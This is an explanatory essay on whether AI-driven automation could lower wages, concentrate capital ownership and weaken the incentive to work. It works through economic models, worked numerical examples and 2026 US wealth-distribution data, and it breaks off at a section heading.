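# Wealth concentration under automation and whether it could break the incentive to work

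## What does it mean to say that automation could break the incentive to work?

Automation is the use of machines and software to do tasks that people would otherwise do for pay. It changes how much an economy produces. It also changes who receives the proceeds, because a task that used to earn someone a wage now earns a return for whoever owns the machine. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have revived an old worry that work may stop being a way to make a living or get ahead, and that people will then stop putting effort into it.

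The worry is a chain of events in which machines take over tasks and income moves from wages to the machines' owners. The owners save much of it and buy more machines, so they come to own a growing part of the economy and automate further. As employers need workers less, workers lose leverage over their pay. Eventually a job no longer covers living costs, or covers them but leaves nothing for buying assets. In response, people work fewer hours, give up looking for jobs, or see no point in training for one.

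The idea that automation could break the incentive to work combines four separate claims: wages fall, ownership concentrates, people stop working, and the economy suffers as a result. Each can be true while the next is false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Shares, wages and fortunes

The labour share is the fraction of a country's income that goes to people for their work, benefits included. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings, land and firms. The economists Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use a simple identity to connect the labour share to pay:

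w = λ × (Y / L)

Here w is the average wage, λ the labour share, Y total output and L the amount of labour employed. The wage therefore depends on the size of the workers' slice and on the size of the whole, and automation usually changes both. Take an imaginary economy of 100 people, all of them employed:

| | Before | Moderate automation | Deep automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
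| Labour share | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Wage per worker | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| Income of machine owners | 4,000 | 7,500 | 10,500 |

Moderate automation cuts the labour share but raises wages by a quarter, while deep automation cuts both. Autor and Kausik's estimates suggest that the United States fits the moderate case, with its falling labour share contributing about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the eleven other rich countries they studied, the combined labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%. Their result assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms with market power keep more of their income, output does not grow to compensate, and wages fall.

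*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, wages rise while income shifts towards capital. Wages fall only if AI replaces labour more easily than existing estimates suggest, as happens when AI becomes a perfect substitute for labour. Those estimates come from economies in which people still did most of the work, so they are weak evidence about machines that could do all of it.

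The labour share can also hide how unevenly wages are distributed. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that a few very highly paid entertainers could keep the labour share well above zero while everyone else's wages shrank indefinitely as a share of the economy.

Income is what a person receives over a year, and wealth is what they own minus what they owe. A young surgeon with large student loans can have a high income and no wealth. Wealth is nearly always distributed more unequally than income. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. When income shifts from wages to capital, these people lose wage income and gain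 nothing from capital.

The incentive to work is what a person gains by working more rather than less, in money, ownership or prospects. A pay cut affects it in two opposing ways. Suppose a warehouse worker's pay drops from $20 to $15 an hour. An hour off now costs her only $15 in lost earnings, which gives her a reason to work less. Economists call this the substitution effect. But her rent has not changed, and she earns $200 less for a 40-hour week. She would have to work more than 53 hours to make up the loss. This gives her a reason to work more, which is called the income effect. Economists cannot tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

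A dividend or a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) makes people richer without changing their hourly pay, so it has only an income effect, which tends to reduce work. The taxes that fund a basic income may also lower take-home pay, which brings back the substitution effect.

### How the four claims come apart

In the imaginary economy, deep automation lowers the wage from 60 to 45. If each of the 100 people owns a hundredth of the machines, each also receives 105 in capital income, which raises their total income from 100 to 150. Wages have fallen, but ownership has not concentrated and everyone is better off. Autor and Kausik give Norway as a partial real-world example, because it invests its oil profits in a state-owned fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

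If one family owns all the machines, the other 99 people live on 45 each. They have no obvious reason to stop working, because wages are their only income. If anything, the income effect pushes them to work longer hours. People can most easily afford to quit under equal ownership, when they receive 105 whether or not they work. So concentration does not by itself lead to idleness, and in this part of the chain it may make idleness less likely.

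People could also stop working without much harm to production once the economy is fully automated, meaning that capital can do every task that employers pay people for. Trammell and Patel accept that society would then no longer have to let people keep a large share of what they earn in order to encourage hard work. If people stopped working earlier, while machines did much of the work but production still depended on people for the rest, the damage would be greater.

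The economy can also suffer without anyone choosing to stop working. This possibility is the core of Martin Ford's argument, discussed below, which is the oldest the chain draws on.

### Work that never buys a stake, and work that does not pay

People who say that work will no longer be worthwhile can mean two different things. The weak form of the claim is that work still pays, perhaps well, but wages never buy a stake in the economy. The strong form is that work pays less than the cost of living, or pays nothing.

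The weak form appears in an essay by the blogger L Rudolf L (2024), *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human labour in almost all the work people are now paid for. The author expects that such AI would make it nearly impossible to achieve exceptional success through one's own labour, and that people would stay roughly in the positions they held at the time of the transition. He worries less about poverty, since governments could pay everyone an income out of the new wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to the essay, restates the point in terms of social mobility, saying that nobody could move up by taking a job or founding a business.

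If that is right, automation could discourage the effort people make to get ahead, such as studying for years, saving, or taking a risk on a new firm. People would still have the ordinary reason to go to work, because their wages would still buy things.

The clearest source for the strong form is Barnett (2025), *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Barnett treats AGI as an enormous addition to the supply of labour. If AI workers multiply faster than the factories, roads and other equipment that make labour productive, each extra worker adds less output and wages fall. Better technology could keep wages up for many years, but Barnett expects innovation to reach physical limits eventually, after which scarce land and energy would push wages down.

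In a purely human economy, when pay falls below subsistence, workers die, labour becomes scarcer and pay recovers. AI workers would remove this floor on wages, because running them could cost far less than keeping a person alive. Barnett puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his personal guesses, not results from the model. He stresses that they concern wages and not welfare, because people might live on dividends, government payments or charity.

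Even the strong form does not remove the incentive to work straight away. Someone whose pay covers half the food bill, and who has no other money, still has a strong reason to earn it. The incentive disappears when pay drops below what it costs to go to work, in fares, childcare or lost benefits. It also weakens when a person's other income is so large that the wage adds little to it. Low wages with no other support leave people destitute, so a population would have little reason to work only if it combined low wages with a decent income from elsewhere.

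### Ford's argument

In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), Martin Ford, the founder of a Silicon Valley software firm, asks the reader to picture the world's consumers as lights drifting through a dark tunnel, with each light's brightness representing that consumer's purchasing power. He then assumes that machines take over perhaps 40 or 50 percent of ordinary jobs and that the people who lose them cannot find others, however hard they try.

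At first, businesses save on wages and their owners grow richer, but then customers become scarce. Ford imagines a salesman who has an hour to sell as many $50 phones as he can. He can knock on a door with the two richest people in America behind it or on one with a thousand average people. He would sell more to the thousand, because even a billionaire wants only a few phones. As sales fall, firms that cannot return their new machines cut more jobs, which removes more customers, until the owners lose their fortunes too. Ford concedes that this closely resembles Karl Marx's prediction that accumulating capital would bring unemployment, falling demand and crisis, but he rejects Marx's remedy.

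In this story, the damage comes from lost spending, not from people choosing to work less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a related argument mathematically. A firm that automates a task keeps the savings, but the sales lost when its former workers spend less are spread across all the firms in the market. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group.

Owners can offset this if they spend enough themselves. If automating a task saves $60 and removes $40 of workers' spending, owners must spend at least two-thirds of the saving in the same market to replace what was lost. Owners who put most of their income into new machines, as they do in the chain, might well spend less than that.

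Ford turns to incentives at the next stage of his book, when he imagines unemployment of at least 75 percent and concludes that government will have to supply most people's income. "A job is essentially a set of incentives", he writes, and the wage is only one of them. Jobs also occupy people's time, give them hope of advancement and induce them to get an education. He thinks an equal income in return for nothing would remove all of these incentives.

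His answer is the "virtual job", a government income that depends on what a person does, above all education, but also community work, journalism and care for the environment. People would keep wages from any remaining ordinary work on top of this income, so that such work stayed worth doing.

Ford would pay for this with a tax equal to the wages that automation eliminates. In his example, a product costs $100 to make, including $40 in wages. Automation cuts wages to $10 and other costs by $10, bringing the total to $60. A new $30 tax, equal to the lost wages, raises the total to $90 and leaves the other $10 of savings as a reward for innovation.

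In one case, Ford does expect people to give up before the jobs have gone. He predicts that once a degree looks like an expensive way into a job that will soon vanish, fewer young people will go to college and more will crowd into trades that are hard to automate, such as plumbing. This is the closest he comes to the last step of the chain. The shift depends on what people expect from a career, so it could happen while current pay is still good.

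Ford admits that his thesis is a hypothesis with little evidence behind it. His historical parallel is the slave economy of the American South, where wealth was concentrated among plantation owners, while poor whites had few opportunities. That economy lasted about two centuries, which hardly suggests a downward spiral. Ford replies that cotton exports sustained it and that the world as a whole has nobody to export to. The reply is fair, but he still has no actual example of the collapse he describes.

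### A chain with several authors

The ownership part of the chain comes from other writers. Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation nearly everything would end up with those who started richest and saved most. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the reinvestment step, in which income shifts towards savers who do not live on wages and helps finance further automation. L Rudolf L makes the point about leverage, that states and other powerful institutions have less reason to care about people whose labour they do not need. A modified version of his essay later became part of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Neither Ford nor any of these writers defends the whole chain.

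Ford agrees with Trammell and Patel that ownership concentrates, but they disagree about whether the economy suffers. Ford argues that concentration leaves businesses with too few customers. Investment then dries up, because no rational owner will pay for new capacity without expecting consumers to buy the output, and the rich suffer along with everyone else. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the owners' savings build ever more productive machines, returns on capital run far above today's, and growth is rapid although most people have little part in it. Anyone who combines the two accounts into one argument has to decide whether it ends in a slump or in a boom that leaves most people out.

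## When does automation cut workers' share of income?

Whether automation cuts workers' share of income depends on how fast machines take over tasks compared with how fast the economy builds machines. Economists study this with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that people or capital perform. A bakery, for example, has to mix dough, shape loaves, watch the ovens and serve customers. People can do every task, but capital can do only those that someone has worked out how to automate. Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built an influential theory of automation on the same idea, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used it to study how AI might affect economic growth.

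### How easily one task replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In the bakery it is low, because extra dough doesn't make up for an unwatched oven. When σ is below 1, a larger share of spending goes to whichever task is scarce. If machines make mixing and shaping almost free, most of the bakery's costs will be the wages of the person at the counter. When σ is above 1, firms and customers switch to whatever has become cheap, so a larger share of spending goes to the tasks machines do.

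Write α for the fraction of tasks that capital can do, K for the amount of capital and L for the amount of labour. As long as labour is scarcer than capital, the model gives:

capital share ÷ labour share = (α / (1 − α))^(1/σ) × (K / L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The first term is the effect of automation, which always moves income towards capital. The effect of the second term depends on σ. When σ is below 1, the term's exponent is negative, so adding machines lowers the capital share. This happens because machines become plentiful and the remaining human tasks limit production. When σ is 1, the amount of capital doesn't affect the shares. When σ is above 1, adding machines lowers the labour share. For example, with σ at 2 and two-thirds of tasks automated, going from 3 to 12 units of capital per worker would cut the labour share from 29% to 17%.

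The answer therefore depends heavily on σ. Autor and Kausik cite studies that estimate it at between 0.5 and 1.5. Their own estimates are 0.92 for the United States and, with a wide margin of error, 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. These estimates favour the case in which capital and labour complement each other, though not overwhelmingly.

### A worked example

Take σ = 0.5, one unit of labour, and people and machines that are equally productive at any task both can do. Output is then:

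Y = 1 / (α²/K + (1 − α)²)

The wage, which is what a little more labour would add to output, is Y² × (1 − α)².

| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1/4 | 3 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3.86 | 1.65 | 43% |
| 3/4 | 3 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 2/3 | 4 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 12 | 6.75 | 5.06 | 75% |

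In the first five rows, capital stays at 3 while automation advances. Output rises and the labour share falls throughout, but the wage climbs to 2.25 and then drops back to its starting level.

The wage falls because automation spreads capital over more tasks and crowds labour into fewer. With half the tasks automated, each automated task uses three times as much capital as each human task uses labour, so labour is scarce and its wage is high. When the same 3 units of capital are spread over two-thirds of the tasks, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5 and the wage falls to 1.65. At three-quarters the ratio is 1, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Automating more tasks after that changes nothing, because the economy has no spare capital to put into them.

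The last two rows show that as saving adds capital, wages recover from a burst of automation long before the labour share does. If two-thirds of tasks are automated, one more unit of capital brings the wage back to 2.25. Bringing the labour share back to 75% takes another eight units, by which time the wage has more than doubled.

Autor and Kausik argue that a lower labour share can raise pay. They start from a theorem that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. In the example, that share is 75% when capital is 3 and about 64% when capital is 12, so the economy in the last row could raise pay by automating a little more. They estimate that the same is true of all twelve countries in their data, and that a 1% fall in the US labour share goes with a rise of about 2.4% in the average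 wage.

The theorem is sound, but the estimate is less reliable. In the formula behind it, the gain from automation grows with the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes the gain. Choosing the unit therefore means assuming how much output a machine adds when it takes over a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo coined the term "so-so" automation for machines that displace workers while adding little, such as a self-service checkout that is barely cheaper than a cashier. If much of the coming automation is so-so, the US estimate is too optimistic.

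### How fast is too fast?

In the table, automation and capital change one at a time. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let both change together. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them, and automation moves up the ranking as computing improves. A typical household decides each year how much to save. The simulation starts with σ at 0.5, 61% of tasks automated and a labour share of 66%.

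| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

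In the two AGI scenarios, wages collapse even though output eventually grows by 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, wages fall because automation has outpaced the growth of the capital stock. They recover once saving has built up enough capital, without any reversal of the technology, but workers have to wait nine years for that, which is a long time to live on a collapsed wage.

The turn can also be abrupt. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are very hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.2). Wages rise ever faster until about 80% of tasks are automated, and shortly after that they begin a fall of around 85%. Someone watching only wages would have no warning, because automation would have been raising pay for a long time until just before the drop.

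Suppose instead that automation removes a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, so some always remain. Let g be the fastest rate at which capital can keep growing once machines do nearly everything. Korinek and Suh's equations then give two thresholds. If automation removes less than (1 − σ) × g of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow as fast as output and the labour share is stable. Between that rate and g, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. Above g, wages collapse. (The printed proposition has the labour share going to one in the middle range, which must be a slip, since wages there grow more slowly than output.) With their parameters, g is 18%, so the thresholds are 9% and 18% a year.

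Capital dominance, in which the labour share falls towards zero, begins at the first of these limits. The economists Bond and Kremens put that limit much lower. In a model that also lets people change how much they work, they find that capital dominates once automation removes roughly 2.4% of the remaining tasks per year, with σ at about 0.5. By the arithmetic above, 2.4% is the limit for an economy whose capital can grow at 4.8% a year.

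The gap between 2.4% and 9% comes largely from different assumptions about saving and the productivity of machines. An economy that can build capital quickly can also absorb automation quickly. Better machines therefore raise the speed limit, even as they help automation approach it.

### Has the pace changed?

Bond and Kremens judge that the United States is below their threshold, but they rely on a 2024 estimate of AI's effect, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

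The Remote Labor Index is one measure of the improvement. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

The share of projects that AI could not do to a professional standard fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months, a drop of 40%. As an automation rate, that would be far above any of the limits. But α measures the tasks that firms across the whole economy can profitably hand to capital, and a benchmark score differs from it in several ways.

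The index covers self-contained work that a freelancer can do on a computer and send to a client. It leaves out jobs that must be done in person, such as nursing, plumbing and farming, and most office work that depends on knowing the firm. It also scores finished projects, and a project fails if one part is bad. Much of the work within projects can therefore be automated while the score stays low, and the score can then jump when the last weak step is fixed.

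A client who cannot tell in advance which projects an agent will botch has to check all of them, and may find it cheaper to hire a person. The 41.3% score also comes from a single model run at high effort. Two other strong models in Anthropic's table scored about 21%, so the figure for a typical firm may be lower.

Whether automation exceeds Bond and Kremens's threshold depends heavily on how quickly firms adopt it. As a rough illustration, suppose the kind of work freelancers do made up a tenth of all the tasks people still do, and firms automated 40% of it. If they did so within a year, they would automate 4% of the remaining tasks, well above the threshold. If they took five years, the rate would be 0.8% a year, well below it. The threshold also assumes that the pace continues indefinitely, so a single fast year would lower the labour share, as in the worked example, without sending it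 to zero.

The 2026 scores therefore do not show that the United States has crossed the threshold, but they make a 2024 calibration a poor guide to which side the country will be on in a few years. To determine whether it has crossed, researchers would need a yearly measure of the work firms have stopped paying people to do, which a benchmark cannot provide.

### When machines can do every task

So far, some tasks have always remained for people. If AI can eventually do all of them, α reaches 1. Korinek and Suh prove that wages in their model then collapse, however much people save. In the worked example, the wage returns to 1, the amount the worker produced without machines in the first row. That wage is 8% of output with 12 units of capital and 1% with 99 units.

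Workers' share of income falls in almost any model in which machines can do everything and keep multiplying. The predicted level of wages is less robust. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell objects that nothing justifies the low level at which Korinek and Suh's wages settle. That level results from how they take a mathematical limit, and an equally reasonable way of taking it would give a different wage.

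His alternative treats robots as similar to extra people. If population and equipment both double, wages stay the same. The effect of robots on wages therefore depends on how much capital a robot takes to build compared with the equipment a worker uses. Suppose half of income goes to labour and half to equipment, and each worker has 4 units of equipment, which in this model gives a wage of 1. If a robot that can replace a person takes 9 units to build, firms do better at first by giving people more equipment, and the wage rises to 1.5 before levelling off. If a robot takes only 1 unit, the wage drops to 0.5. In both cases, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

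Wages can still fall in a version of Trammell's model where investors can move capital between uses that help workers and uses that need no workers. For example, investors will stop buying delivery vans that need drivers if warehouses that run themselves are sufficiently more profitable. Drivers then have fewer vans to drive and produce less. Wages fall towards zero if technology improves only the uses that need no workers, but rise if it improves the other uses equally fast.

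Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages settle when computing power is the scarce resource. He assumes that AI can in principle do any work, including physical and social work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples of supplementary work.

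The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people cannot keep up with a growing supply of machines. People may go on doing this work alongside AI, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human. In both cases, wages cannot exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker. If replacing an hour of a technician's work would use compute that could earn $30 elsewhere, no employer will pay the technician more than $30 for that hour. Supplementary work stays human when the people doing it earn less than it would cost to replace them.

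The cap is fixed while compute keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10^21. On those figures, the computers could replace between a thousand and a hundred thousand people. Labour's share would therefore shrink gradually as compute grew towards a physical limit, which one estimate puts at 10^54, rather than vanish as soon as AGI was invented.

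Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below what they were before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would work in the AI economy only if it paid them at least as much.

Restrepo's result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's, though the two seem to conflict. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no compute, which corresponds to the first row of the worked example, where the wage is 1. The wage in that example never falls below 1 either. But it does fall well below the 2.25 that workers earned when half the tasks were automated, so people who had come to depend on 2.25 would still take a large pay cut.

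The path of wages also matters, and it depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that when compute is scarce, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. When compute is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each discovery takes effect at once. Workers whose tasks nobody can yet automate earn large premiums, but lose them suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated.

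Two replies to Restrepo examine whether some work could escape the cap. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on the observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, can take far more computation than mathematics. If physical bottleneck tasks need enough compute, people keep doing them for a long time and labour keeps a positive share of income. That share lasts indefinitely only if some tasks are impossible to automate or the supply of compute stops growing. Otherwise, the large amount of compute that physical tasks need only delays Restrepo's result.

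*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is verification. In its model, AI agents whose work nobody verifies produce output that looks valuable but is not, so people shift to directing the agents, verifying their results and accepting liability for them. This plausibly describes firms that use unreliable agents today. It is a weaker answer to Restrepo, who assumes that AI can do all work, which would include verification. The argument answers his only if people remain better than AI at verifying, or if customers and courts insist on holding a human responsible.

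### Land, energy and other things nobody can build

Restrepo's guarantee for wages holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them.

Doubling the number of workers, machines and factories on the same amount of land produces less than twice as much, and Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence depends on this. In the simplest of Trammell's examples, output is the square root of the total number of workers and machines. One worker with no machines produces 1 and earns a wage of 0.5. Adding 99 machines raises output to 10, but an extra worker now adds about 0.05, so the wage falls by 90%, to 0.05. The landowners' income rises from 0.5 to 5, and the owners of the machines receive just under 5.

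A common reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Barnett accepts that the principle means people will have something to sell, but argues that it doesn't help because it sets no minimum price.

Better technology can offset the shortage only while innovation continues, and Barnett argues that innovation must eventually end. He calculates that productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing about the very long run but lends little support to his one-in-three chance of a wage crash within 20 years. For that he relies on his other argument, that a fast-growing AI workforce would face a shortage of equipment.

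How soon scarcity would matter is an open question. Trammell thinks natural resources receive too small a share of income to hold wages down much under conditions close to today's. Korinek and Suh find that a small share can be enough. In their original business-as-usual scenario, wages keep rising because there is an endless supply of tasks for humans. When they add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no scarcer than capital. Their simulation leaves out any technology for using the resource more efficiently, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

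### Would people still pay for people?

All these models assume that buyers care about the product and not about who made it. But some goods, such as a concert by human musicians, require people however well robots perform. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society might keep for people, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

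The Forethought essay on whether labour is a luxury, which Trammell wrote, begins with the best case for this view. Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1, so the consumer has no strong preference for human-made goods. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, so someone who already has plenty of appliances values a concert ticket more than a large number of additional appliances. With one unit of human work per person, labour receives 20% of spending when K is 3, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

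Machines could build other machines without human labour while people still earn most of what consumers spend. Economists' models tend to rule this out because they treat consumer goods and machines as a single "output". If labour is essential to that output, it is also essential to building machines, which is hard to believe of a robot factory. Models that separate the two allow for this possibility.

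Forethought nevertheless expects human-made goods to slow but not stop the fall in the labour share, mainly because inventors keep creating new things worth buying. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have wrongly predicted that singers would one day earn nearly all income, since people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts. The prediction would have missed cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, nobody else can make Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of US soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals kept introducing new drinks. AI would presumably speed up this kind of invention.

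Human company also takes time. In a world of superb machine-made entertainment, someone might turn down a free ticket to a mediocre play because she could spend the evening on something better. Some machine-made goods would keep their value however many there were. Countries want armies and litigants want lawyers largely because the other side has them, so they may never have enough.

Evidence on spending supports both halves of the argument. Forethought cites a study by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. The US labour share fell anyway as the country grew richer, because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6%, so live performance would have to grow enormously to replace everyone else's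 pay.

These are analogies more than proofs, and the soda example is weaker than it looks, because people don't care whether a person made their soft drink. People do pay to watch human chess players, even though computers can beat them. But that taste alone wouldn't preserve labour's share of income. The people with most of the money would also have to keep spending it on other people's work, and Forethought expects wealth to collect instead with those who prefer to compete by owning more.

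## Why would income from capital gather in few hands?

A higher capital share does not by itself concentrate ownership. In the imaginary economy where each person owned a hundredth of the machines, ownership stayed equal however much income the machines earned. Ownership of an asset can also be concentrated without much effect on incomes if the asset earns little. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, and that this adds very little to income inequality.

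When ownership is already unequal, a higher capital share does widen income gaps, because it gives more weight to the more unequal kind of income. The British economist James Meade used a simple formula for this composition effect in 1964:

top 1%'s share of all income = α_net × their share of capital income + (1 − α_net) × their share of labour income

Here α_net is the net capital share, which is capital's share of income after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) applies the formula to the United States in 1980, when the top 1% received about 15% of capital income and 8% of labour income. At those figures, a one-percentage-point rise in the capital share raises the top 1%'s share of all income by only 0.07 points. Their share actually rose by about ten points between 1980 and 2012. A shift from labour to capital income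 could have produced that rise alone only if the capital share had grown by more than 140 points, so most of the increase must have come from changes in who received each kind of income.

### Who owns American wealth now

The composition effect would be much larger if the capital share rose most of the way to 100%, and its size would then depend on how people divide the ownership of capital at the start. In its Distributional Financial Accounts, the Federal Reserve estimates this division for the United States by combining national totals with a household survey. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports the figures for the second quarter of 2026:

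| Households, by wealth | Share of household wealth |
|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 15% |
| Rest of the top 1% | 17.5% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% |

The top 1%'s share of wealth, 32.5%, is the highest since the series began in 1989. The bottom half's share was 3.5% in 1989, rose to 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash. Company shares are distributed even more unequally than wealth overall, and the top 1% own about 51% of shares and funds.

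If all income came from wealth, and everyone kept their present fraction of it, the top 1% would receive about a third of all income. If it all came from company shares and funds, they would receive half. Trammell and Patel reach the same conclusion using Gini coefficients. If every kind of capital became equally productive, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now, which they put at 0.75. Ownership of publicly traded shares is more unequal, with a coefficient they put at well over 0.9.

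They expect shares to gain more than other assets, so people whose main asset is a home would gain less. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to the production of computers, robots or energy. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares in any form. Only 19.0% of families owned shares directly in 2025, although the typical direct holding had grown by 83% to $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*).

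Much of the recent concentration comes from the stock market. US household wealth grew by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* that stocks accounted for $10.7 trillion of the increase. In the year to that quarter, the top 1%'s share of all household financial assets rose from 35.1% to 36.5%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

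Osmonbekov (2026) calculates in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since the end of 2019, to nearly $28 trillion, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%. The top 0.1% hold more than half of their assets in shares and funds, while the rest of the top 1% own more property.

These figures do not measure automation. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the split at the top looked to him like a product of recent shocks, not of a deep change in the economy. He also pointed out that the Fed assumes every group holds the same mix of shares, so one cannot tell from its accounts whether the richest own more AI companies. The accounts also don't track particular families, so a household that sold its firm last year counts the same as one that has been rich for a century.

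### How one fortune outgrows another

Unequal starting wealth does not by itself make inequality grow. Suppose one family has $100 million and another has $1 million, and both live entirely on their investments. If both earn 5% a year and reinvest the same fraction of their returns, the first will stay 100 times as rich as the second.

The ratio between two fortunes changes when they grow at different rates. A family that earns 6% on its wealth and reinvests 80% of that income grows its wealth by 4.8% a year. One that earns 4% and reinvests 20% grows its wealth by 0.8%. If both start with the same amount, after 50 years the first has more than ten times its original wealth and the second has about one and a half times.

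Wages counteract the concentration of wealth, because saving from pay can greatly increase a worker's small savings but barely changes a billionaire's fortune. A worker with $5,000 in the bank who saves another $5,000 from her pay has doubled her wealth. Falling wages would therefore weaken one of the main ways people without wealth catch up.

The rich tend to save a larger share of their income than other people do. Piketty, whose book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) revived the study of wealth inequality, attributes this to their spending a smaller share on necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, because the share saved keeps rising all the way up the income scale, even among people far too rich to worry about food or rent.

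The rich also seem to earn higher returns. Good investment advice costs about the same for small and large funds, so a large fund can buy more of it. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

For households, the main evidence comes from Andreas Fagereng and his co-authors, who measured returns to wealth in Norway. As cited by Moll and colleagues, they found that luck accounts for about 74% of the differences in returns, and lasting differences between individuals account for the rest. Those lasting differences matter more than their share suggests, because good and bad luck partly cancel over a lifetime while a lasting advantage compounds. A fortune that earns 7% a year instead of 5%, with everything reinvested, is about 76% larger after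 30 years. The measurement alone does not explain the advantage, which could come from skill, from taking more risk, or from access to investments that other people cannot buy.

Private companies are the clearest case of unequal access. Much of each year's economic growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, often by taking customers from older ones. While such a firm is private, its founders, early employees and private investors receive nearly all the gains. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They link this to the growing importance of secret technology. A large investor can send experts to inspect the technology, but a small one has to guess and so will pay less for the shares.

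Their example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which a sovereign fund could buy into and an ordinary retirement saver could not. Such barriers can fall when a company goes public. Musk's SpaceX, a rocket and AI company, began trading on the stock market in June 2026, as Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reports. The listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire. Small investors can now own part of SpaceX, but only at a price that reflects all its earlier growth.

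### Fortunes that last until they are lost

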